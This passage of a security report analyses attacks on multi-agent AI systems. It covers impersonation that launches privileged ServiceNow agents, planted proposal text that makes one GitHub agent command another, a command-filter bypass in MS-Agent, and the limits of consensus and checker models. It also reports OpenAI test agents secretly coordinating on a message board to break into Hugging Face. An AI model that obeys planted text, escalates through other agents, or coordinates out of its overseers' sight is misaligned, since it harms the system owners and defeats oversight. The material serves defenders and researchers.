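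AppOmni says that this impersonation alone posed little risk. An attacker could have sent support staff a misleading message in an administrator's name, but couldn't have seen the reply. The greater danger was that an impostor could also run AI agents. ServiceNow's interface for A2A requests required a login, but AppOmni found a less protected interface to the same orchestration software. Through it, an impostor could start an agent that could create records anywhere in the system. In AppOmni's demonstration, that agent created a new account with full administrator rights.

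The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the orchestration software had wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator, so the attacker could confirm the changes. Better resistance to planted text would have made no difference, because the software was carrying out a clear request and no part of the attack required the agent to misinterpret its instructions.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the powerful agent. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosted, but customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves. The company confirmed the flaw in the public catalogue on 12 January 2026. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

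The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added its own assessment two days later and listed exploitation as "none". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reported no known attacks. These reports suggest that the flaw was not exploited before disclosure, when few people would have known about it, but they are weaker evidence about later attacks on customers who were slow to update.

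AppOmni calls the repair a "point-in-time" fix because customers can build equally powerful agents and connect them just as carelessly. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever outside software links a person to an account, and switching off unused agents. Unused agents are a risk because any active agent could run through this route, even if the company had never made it available in a chat.

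### Comments that start a privileged agent

A 2026 case shows how an agent can give a stranger's text the authority of a trusted account. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two flaws in the agents that helped manage the public GitHub repository where Google develops its Agent Development Kit. The flaws were not in the toolkit that other developers use.

Anyone on GitHub could propose a change to the code. A triage agent read each proposal, labelled it and posted comments. A more powerful agent reviewed code but acted only on commands in comments by trusted people, such as the repository's collaborators. However, Google had given the triage agent a collaborator's account, so the reviewing agent treated its comments as trusted.

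A stranger could therefore get the triage agent to post a command for the powerful agent by planting text in a proposal. As with the signed message in the hiring example, the account check showed which agent had posted the command but not who had determined its content.

Lisichkin tested this route in a laboratory copy of the repository's automation. The triage agent ignored the first attempt but followed a later version. The powerful agent then gave access to a token that could edit other people's comments and submit approvals in the name of GitHub's automation account. The token couldn't add code to the repository, but an attacker could have used it to fake a convincing review history for a malicious proposal, in the hope that a maintainer would accept the proposal.

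Google received the report on 2 June 2026, accepted it the next day and later hardened the repository. It declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, but it credited the finding. Lisichkin agrees that human review and similar safeguards prevented the flaws from compromising the repository.

Within days of the discovery, Google added new automation with the same weakness. One agent analysed reports from the public, and its comments could start another agent that wrote code to fix the reported problem. The second agent's software held more valuable credentials, including a key to a Google Cloud account. A filter was supposed to restrict the second agent to two programs, but Lisichkin found several ways to make those programs run other commands. A stranger who filed a report could have obtained the credentials.

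Lisichkin reported this on 5 June. Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July, although the agent's account token still had broad access. Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. It judged the impact lower than it first appeared, because code passed through another internal review before entering Google's own codebase. Lisichkin couldn't establish from public information whether the stolen token would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

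Pillar Security, Lisichkin's company, calls this the first practical case of one agent attacking another in a real production system. The weakness was in a live repository, and Google confirmed it. But Lisichkin tested the first route on a copy, and AppOmni had already shown agents recruiting one another in a commercial product, though not on a customer's live system. The claim is better supported if it refers to the location of the flaw rather than to an attack on a victim.

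The incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) blurs this distinction further. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry, treats the finding as a breach of obligations to protect intellectual property. An estimate of criminal attacks on agents based on the number of entries would include at least one report by researchers who were helping the vendor.

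### When a single agent is enough

Many flaws in agent software have little to do with orchestration. MS-Agent, a toolkit from ModelScope, lets an agent run commands on its host computer. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an official warning of 2 March, describes a flaw in the filter meant to block dangerous commands. The filter looked for known bad patterns, so an attacker could get past it with a command that didn't match them. An agent that read a document containing such a command might run it.

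In MS-Agent, the wrongly trusted component was the filter. The attack didn't need a false identity or a corrupted message between agents, and it would still work if the system contained only the agent that read the hostile text. AppOmni's ticket attack would fail under that test because the agent that categorised the ticket couldn't copy records. Google's triage agent could only read, label and comment, so an attacker needed its link to the more powerful agent.

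By the same test, the route from the public agent to the agent that wrote code in Google's newer automation was an orchestration failure, while the weak command filter was an ordinary software bug, like the one in MS-Agent. Fixing the filter would have limited what an attacker could run, but strangers could still have started the privileged agent. Closing the route would have kept them out, but anyone who reached the agent another way could still have exploited the filter.

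CERT recommends replacing lists of forbidden commands with strict lists of permitted ones, and isolating agents that can run commands. Google's filter shows why isolation also matters. It permitted only two programs, but those programs could start others.

ServiceNow's impersonation flaw is a more borderline case, but it makes sense to count it as an attack on orchestration because the false identity gave the attacker control over which agent acted and what it did. The shared password was a conventional mistake that an engineer could have found without knowing anything about language models. By AppOmni's account, however, most of the damage would have come from the orchestration software and the agents behind it.

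Underhill (2026), in *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents*, quotes a security executive who links the bug to agents becoming "orchestration layers" in businesses. That may be a fair concern about the industry, but labeling this bug an orchestration problem could lead a company to respond by signing messages between its agents, which would leave it vulnerable to the bug.

The MS-Agent flaw also doesn't count as vendor-confirmed. CERT notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received no statement when it published its warning. A flaw can get an official catalogue number without the vendor's agreement, so having one doesn't show that the vendor confirmed it.

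### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the network's entire database. Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor. Publishing such a key is normally safe if the database limits what its holder may do, but Moltbook hadn't set those limits.

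The database contained about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In those conversations, some agents had shared credentials for other services, including keys to OpenAI accounts, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. An attacker with an agent's token could have posted and sent messages as that agent. Checking the token would not have revealed the impersonation, because the token, unlike a copied name or a false agent card, was genuine.

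Outsiders could also edit existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one on the live site. Since other agents read the posts, an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular one and reached many agents at once. This would have been communication poisoning, but the attacker could have changed the stored post before agents read it instead of intercepting a message.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first repair followed at 23:29, but Wiz kept finding more open tables. Outsiders could read private messages until 00:13 and change posts until 00:44, and the last repair came at 01:00. The quick response limited the time available to anyone who learned of the flaw from the disclosure, but it couldn't undo any earlier access. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently. Wiz showed that an intruder could have exploited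 the flaw but did not show that one had.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook could not tell whether a supposed agent was a language model or a person using a simple program. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that weak verification and poor key protection together made large-scale impersonation possible. Protecting the tokens perfectly would not have solved the verification problem, since an attacker could still have registered a new agent under a misleading name.

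Moltbook had no orchestrator that assigned tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about orchestrated teams. It is more relevant to companies whose agents read public forums. For a time, Moltbook did not protect its accounts, so an agent that treated a post as advice from a well-known peer could have been following an impostor.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of these cases reaches the fourth grade, though some evidence suggests that outsiders are trying to manipulate a live agent. Lisichkin found that another researcher had already manipulated Google's triage agent into posting a harmless test phrase. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of other people's attempts to plant instructions in the repository. Those attempts don't show that anyone reached the more powerful agents or intended a crime.

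Google has also searched billions of public web pages for planted instructions. According to *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), its researchers mostly found experiments and pranks. A few pages tried to make AI assistants delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to work. The search wouldn't have found attacks in private emails, company tickets or messages between agents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant text.

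In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the largest known break-in by a group of agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found one another on a secret message board and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Fortune (2026) dates the intrusion to 9 July and Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. There was no outside attacker, and nobody had impersonated an agent or planted the goal, so the case concerns how agents behave unprompted.

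*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI will respond with new training that teaches its models to distrust instructions other agents send outside approved channels. If the training works, it could also reduce communication poisoning by making it harder for attackers to mislead the models through unofficial channels. It would help less in cases like Google's, where the hostile instruction arrived through an approved channel.

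### Who publishes cases, and what they leave out

Security companies found most of these flaws, and they also sell protection against them. AppOmni (2025) launched AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow's agents, on 19 November 2025, the same month the press reported its ticket attack. AppOmni's account of the attack recommends AgentGuard several times. Unit 42's article also lists Palo Alto Networks products that can help.

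The replies from ServiceNow and Google are the best available check on the researchers' claims, and neither company had reason to repair flaws that didn't exist. But commercial interest probably affects which products researchers examine. AppOmni says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the ServiceNow applications involved, so it had a good reason to look there. A less popular product with the same weakness might receive no attention, so its absence from the public record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

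The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Weaker products, wider use of agents or more researchers could explain this, and the count alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Case reports also rarely include a count of failed attempts. Lisichkin mentions that the triage agent resisted at first, but not how many versions of the text failed. AppOmni and Unit 42 describe successful attacks without saying how often they repeated them. Shapira and colleagues include failures, but their 11 main cases and five further ones are a selection, so the ratio between them isn't a success rate. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these reports can show only that an attack worked at least once.

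The missing count of attempts matters a great deal for attacks that depend on a model's response. An attack that works once in three attempts would threaten almost any company that processes tickets from the public, while one that works once in 10,000 might still succeed eventually but would give the company far more chances to notice it. The count matters less for ServiceNow's shared secret or Moltbook's database, because ordinary software gave every intruder the same access.

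Experts also disagree about how severe the same bug is. *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the MS-Agent bug 6.5 out of 10, or medium. BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection* rates it 9.8, or critical. A company that immediately repairs only critical flaws would do so for this one under the second score but not under the first.

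Google and Pillar Security disagreed for a different reason. Pillar emphasised that a stranger could trigger a privileged agent and obtain its credentials, while Google emphasised that any change made with those credentials had to pass reviews before reaching its finished code. Both points are correct, and the severity depends on how reliably a maintainer would spot a forged approval, which neither company measured.

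## What official guidance and protocol standards ask for

ServiceNow, Google and Moltbook each repaired a flaw after a researcher found it. Companies that build their own teams of agents need advice they can apply before someone finds a flaw, and cyber security agencies from five countries published such advice in spring 2026. The agencies ask for proof of each agent's identity, narrow permissions and human approval of risky actions. The A2A standard supports several of these protections but leaves some optional. The agencies also recommend consensus among agents and a second model that checks the first, but these measures protect less than they seem to when all the models read the same hostile text.

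### The five-country guidance

Six agencies jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026): the Directorate's cyber security centre, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

The agencies attribute impersonation mainly to stolen credentials. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal if an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. The thief can then perform sensitive operations in the agent's name. Monitoring tools may not detect this, because they flag departures from normal behaviour and the activity appears to come from a trusted agent.

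The agencies also warn that attackers can publish malicious agents or tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, much as GPT-4o chose the more flattering flight-booking card. The agencies therefore want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an attacker can alter a genuine message between agents, replay an old one or spoof a new one. Any of these could inject a command into the receiving agent. The agencies also list communication poisoning and identity spoofing among the ways an attacker could make one agent act against the others in its system.

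This guidance is consistent with the experiments and documented cases, but it adds no evidence about how often such attacks succeed. Its scenarios are invented, including one in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, gains the agent's wide access to company finances, and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the hiring example, since applicants' records are sensitive. The agencies also suggest looking for lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping steps that have little value.

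Yet the same document explains how to approve high-stakes actions by agents, which would be unnecessary if nobody allowed them. Its conclusion more mildly recommends starting with low-risk tasks. In a follow-up of 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI and to expand agents' autonomy as confidence grows. The sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work and have evidence from their own systems before going further. The agencies don't say how much evidence would be enough.

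### Which control addresses which attack

The guidance contains well over a hundred recommendations, and the table covers the eight most relevant to orchestration. For each control, the last column gives an example of an attack that the control would miss if used alone.

| Control | What the agencies ask for | Attack it mainly addresses | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct cryptographic identity | Each agent has its own keys or certificates | Identity spoofing | A genuine agent that repeats planted text |
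| Mutual authentication | Both ends of a connection prove who they are | Identity spoofing, and communication poisoning in transit | A false message from the genuine sender |
| Trusted registry | The system refuses any agent or key missing from an approved list | Identity spoofing | A dishonest agent that the company has approved |
| Explicit control flows | Designers set limits on what agents may plan | Intent breaking | False data that triggers a permitted step |
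| Permission check at each call | A central service checks identity and authority for every request | Identity spoofing and intent breaking | A harmful request within the agent's permissions |
| Separated roles | Different agents orchestrate, read and act | Intent breaking | Planted text that the reading agent passes on |
| Expiring delegation | Authority passed to another agent ends at a set time | Identity spoofing with stolen credentials | Misuse before that time |
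| Human approval | A person approves high-impact actions in advance | All three, just before the harm | An impostor who can approve requests |

Checking permissions at each call keeps an agent from relying on an old decision and gives the system a chance to refuse the call. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks a scheduling tool's permissions only at start-up. An attacker later takes over the tool, and the agent keeps using sensitive account functions because it still has the original approval.

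The check also has to consider who is asking. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has wide access to company computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the employee's do not. Checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's would block the request.

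Separating roles did not stop the hiring attack, because the planted text still passed from the agent that read to the agent that acted. The agencies ask for strict controls on hand-overs between agents but don't specify what those controls should check. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels for instructions and data would be one way to meet the request, though Peters-Gill and colleagues found that fewer tasks were completed with it.

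The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". But a sender can still deny a message sent over mutual TLS. Both ends hold the keys that protect it, so a saved copy can't prove to an investigator which of them wrote it. A digital signature can, and the guidance separately recommends signing commands and instructions. It also recommends a freshness check, such as a timestamp, because a replayed message still has a valid signature.

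The agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide when human approval is required. If the orchestrator made that decision, text that misled it about the task could also lead it to skip approval.

### What A2A version 1.0 requires

A company could apply all these controls to its own agents, but when it calls another firm's agent, it depends partly on what the shared protocol requires. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that developers can depart from with good reason, and "may" for options.

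| Protection | Status in A2A |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in live systems | Required |
| The caller checks the remote agent's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| The remote agent authenticates every request | Required, by the methods it declares |
| The remote agent checks the caller's authority for every request | Required, under rules its owner sets |
| The owner signs the agent's card | Optional |
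| The caller verifies a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| The caller keeps its own store of trusted keys | Optional |
| The caller authenticates task updates sent to its web address | Required |
| The caller checks that an update belongs to a task it created | Recommended |

These rules protect the remote agent better than they protect the caller. They require the remote agent to authenticate whoever contacts it, but only recommend that the caller check the remote agent's certificate. A caller that skips this check could open an encrypted connection to an impostor.

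AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for one toolkit, describes signing a card and verifying it as independent features that developers have to switch on. A company may therefore sign its card and have customers who never check the signature, while customers who want to check may find that most of the available cards are unsigned.

A signed card may include the web address of the public key needed to check it, but an impostor's card can include one too. The caller therefore needs the genuine company's key in its own store, which A2A leaves optional. Ghumare likewise advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

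The standard's security provisions describe signatures for cards but not for individual messages, so they wouldn't reveal a change made by a compromised gateway.

Task updates are also coordination metadata. For long tasks, the remote agent can send progress reports to a web address that the caller provides. A forged failure report might lead an orchestrator to look for a remedy, as in the attack Triedman and colleagues designed. A2A requires the caller to authenticate these reports. It also warns that genuine reports may arrive twice, so the caller should handle duplicates without repeating an action.

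A2A also has a procedure for human approval. A remote agent can pause a task and state what permission it needs. If the caller is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until a person answers. The standard recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in the chain can see a credential passed back through it. Developers can still agree to send credentials through the chain, but the standard then recommends restricting each one to the agent that requested it. Ghumare adds that pausing grants no permission by itself, and that an agent must not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task.

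An agent can therefore comply fully with A2A without meeting the five-country guidance, because it can leave its card unsigned and no standard A2A registry exists for callers to consult. This flexibility makes the protocol easier to adopt, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and AWS have integrated it into their platforms. But each company using the protocol has to add the missing protections itself or require them in its contracts.

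Version 1.0 was still current in September 2026, when Ghumare published the second part of the developers' guide, but not every agent had moved to it. The official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the standard, and the toolkits include a mode for communicating with agents that still use version 0.3.

### Spoofing in three protocols

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) rates A2A and two alternatives on 14 weaknesses. The alternatives are the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which usually relies on a central registry of agents, and CORAL, which combines a messaging server with blockchain payments. One of the weaknesses is spoofing in discovery, where an attacker forges the information that agents use to find one another.

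| Protocol | Rating from its design | Final rating | Basis for the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Earlier publications, with no new test |
| ACP | Partly protected | Partly protected | A simulation the researchers built |
| CORAL | Partly protected | Vulnerable | 50 trials on the official server |

CORAL's result is the most informative because the tests found two faults that a review of the design alone would have missed. The design uses cryptographic identities, but the server accepted an invented agent name in all 50 trials and let the impostor listen to the session. In another test, the server accepted a correct session number with an invalid secret key every time.

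CORAL rejected every altered or replayed message because it ties each message to an open connection. ACP failed the same tests, but the researchers had deliberately turned on only part of its signature checking to imitate a careless installation. The results show what can happen when security features are optional, and a stricter ACP setup might have passed.

The ratings are a poor basis for choosing a protocol. A2A scored worst overall, but it was the only one of the three that Louck and colleagues judged entirely from other people's work. Seven of CORAL's 14 final ratings are theoretical, meaning that the researchers couldn't test them. The comparison also appeared four months before A2A version 1.0. However, its main criticism of A2A on spoofing still applies, because version 1.0 doesn't require signed cards either.

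### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how an agent should prove its identity and authority, but it has not yet produced a standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper of 5 February, sets out a possible project. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference programme entry, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a planned project to demonstrate methods in practice. By June, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

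The response suggests strong demand for a common approach. A demonstration would also help organisations apply the five-country guidance, which lists several ways to give agents identities but doesn't explain how to combine them.

### When several agents agree

The five-country guidance recommends that more than one agent approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. It suggests using redundant agents that check one another's output. It warns that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms", but doesn't explain how to reconcile that risk with its advice to have agents approve actions and check one another.

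The usual argument for consensus assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Suppose that three agents vote on whether to approve an action, and each wrongly approves a harmful one with probability p. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them approve it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 10%, this comes to 2.8%. Requiring all three to agree reduces it to p³, or 0.1%.

Planted text can easily break the assumption that agents' errors are independent. If the agents run the same model and read the same document, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others. The table compares independent errors with two alternatives, and each agent fails 10% of the time in every column. In the middle column, 5% of attacks fool all three agents together, and the agents' remaining errors are independent.

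| Rule for approval | Independent errors | Half of each agent's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three agree | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding more agents wouldn't bring the middle column below 5%, because some attacks work on all of them. The percentages are illustrative, and a real attacker could do better by looking for text that works on every agent. Mao and colleagues recorded this kind of shared error, in which a checking sub-agent followed the same planted instruction as the agent it was checking.

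Using different models should help to the extent that they are vulnerable to different attacks, but giving the agents different evidence would probably help more. If a false notice in an application form says that Slack is unavailable, three agents that read the form may all accept it, whereas one agent that tries to connect to Slack will find that it works. The guidance supports this approach by recommending that critical facts be confirmed against multiple sources.

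Consensus is more useful against a single compromised agent, which has only one vote if the other agents reach their own conclusions from evidence it can't change. The votes also need to be authenticated, or the attacker could forge the others, as in OWASP's scenario of false consensus messages.

### A second model as a checker

The agencies also recommend a secondary agent that compares each new task with the organisation's policy before the task runs. This has a similar problem if the checker reads the same hostile text as the agent it is checking, because an attacker can write text that targets both. If a note causes the orchestrator to treat an email to an outside address as required by company policy, it may have the same effect on the checker.

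The checker's overall error rate can therefore be misleading. The share of attacks that get past both models is

p × m

where p is the share that fools the first model and m is the share of those that the checker then misses. Suppose the first model falls for 10% of attacks. A checker that misses 10% of all attacks might seem to reduce the total to 1%. But if it misses 60% of the attacks that fooled the first model, the total is 6%. A company that tests its checker only on a general collection of attacks would not learn this.

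One answer is to give the checker only the user's original request and the proposed action, without the documents the agents have read. In the hiring example, the checker would compare "send a summary to Julie on Slack" with an email of the full records to an unknown address, and the mismatch would be obvious. Hostile text could still reach the checker inside the proposed message, and the checker would sometimes block a sensible action because it couldn't see the reason for it. For simple limits, such as a list of permitted recipients, ordinary software is safer.

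Checking models can still help. In Wang and Mannby's small test, a checking agent that had been warned about unreliable files caught most of the forged records it read. But the attacker hadn't written the forgeries to fool a forewarned checker, so the result may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

### The case for layers

Defenders can reply that these objections concern each control on its own, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using the controls together and advise against relying on any single mechanism. A control that stops only some attacks can still be worthwhile if another limits the damage when the first fails.

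In the hiring example, suppose planted text fools both the orchestrator and the checking model. The notification agent's credential might permit messages only to company staff, so the email to an outsider would fail. If the company has to allow outside email, it could require a person to approve sending complete records. If that person approves the request by mistake, the database agent's limited access could keep the loss to applicants for one job opening instead of every applicant the company has ever had. Logs that the agents can't edit would help investigators work out what happened.

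This is a good argument, and the Google case supports it because humans reviewed the manipulated agents' work before the code was finished. But it assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. Three language models that read the same cover letter provide protection closer to that of one layer than three. ServiceNow's confirmation step failed to stop the impostor because it relied on the same false login as the request.

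Human approval can also become a weaker layer of defense as the number of requests grows. Louck and colleagues discuss consent fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts begin to approve them out of habit. Requiring approval only for a few serious actions makes people more likely to read each request, but it leaves the other layers to handle all remaining actions.

The agencies emphasise reversibility, including the ability to return a system to an earlier state. This works well for a changed database record or a faulty update but does little for stolen data, because nobody can recall the applicants' details once an outsider has read them. A company handling such records therefore needs its strongest controls in place before the message is sent.
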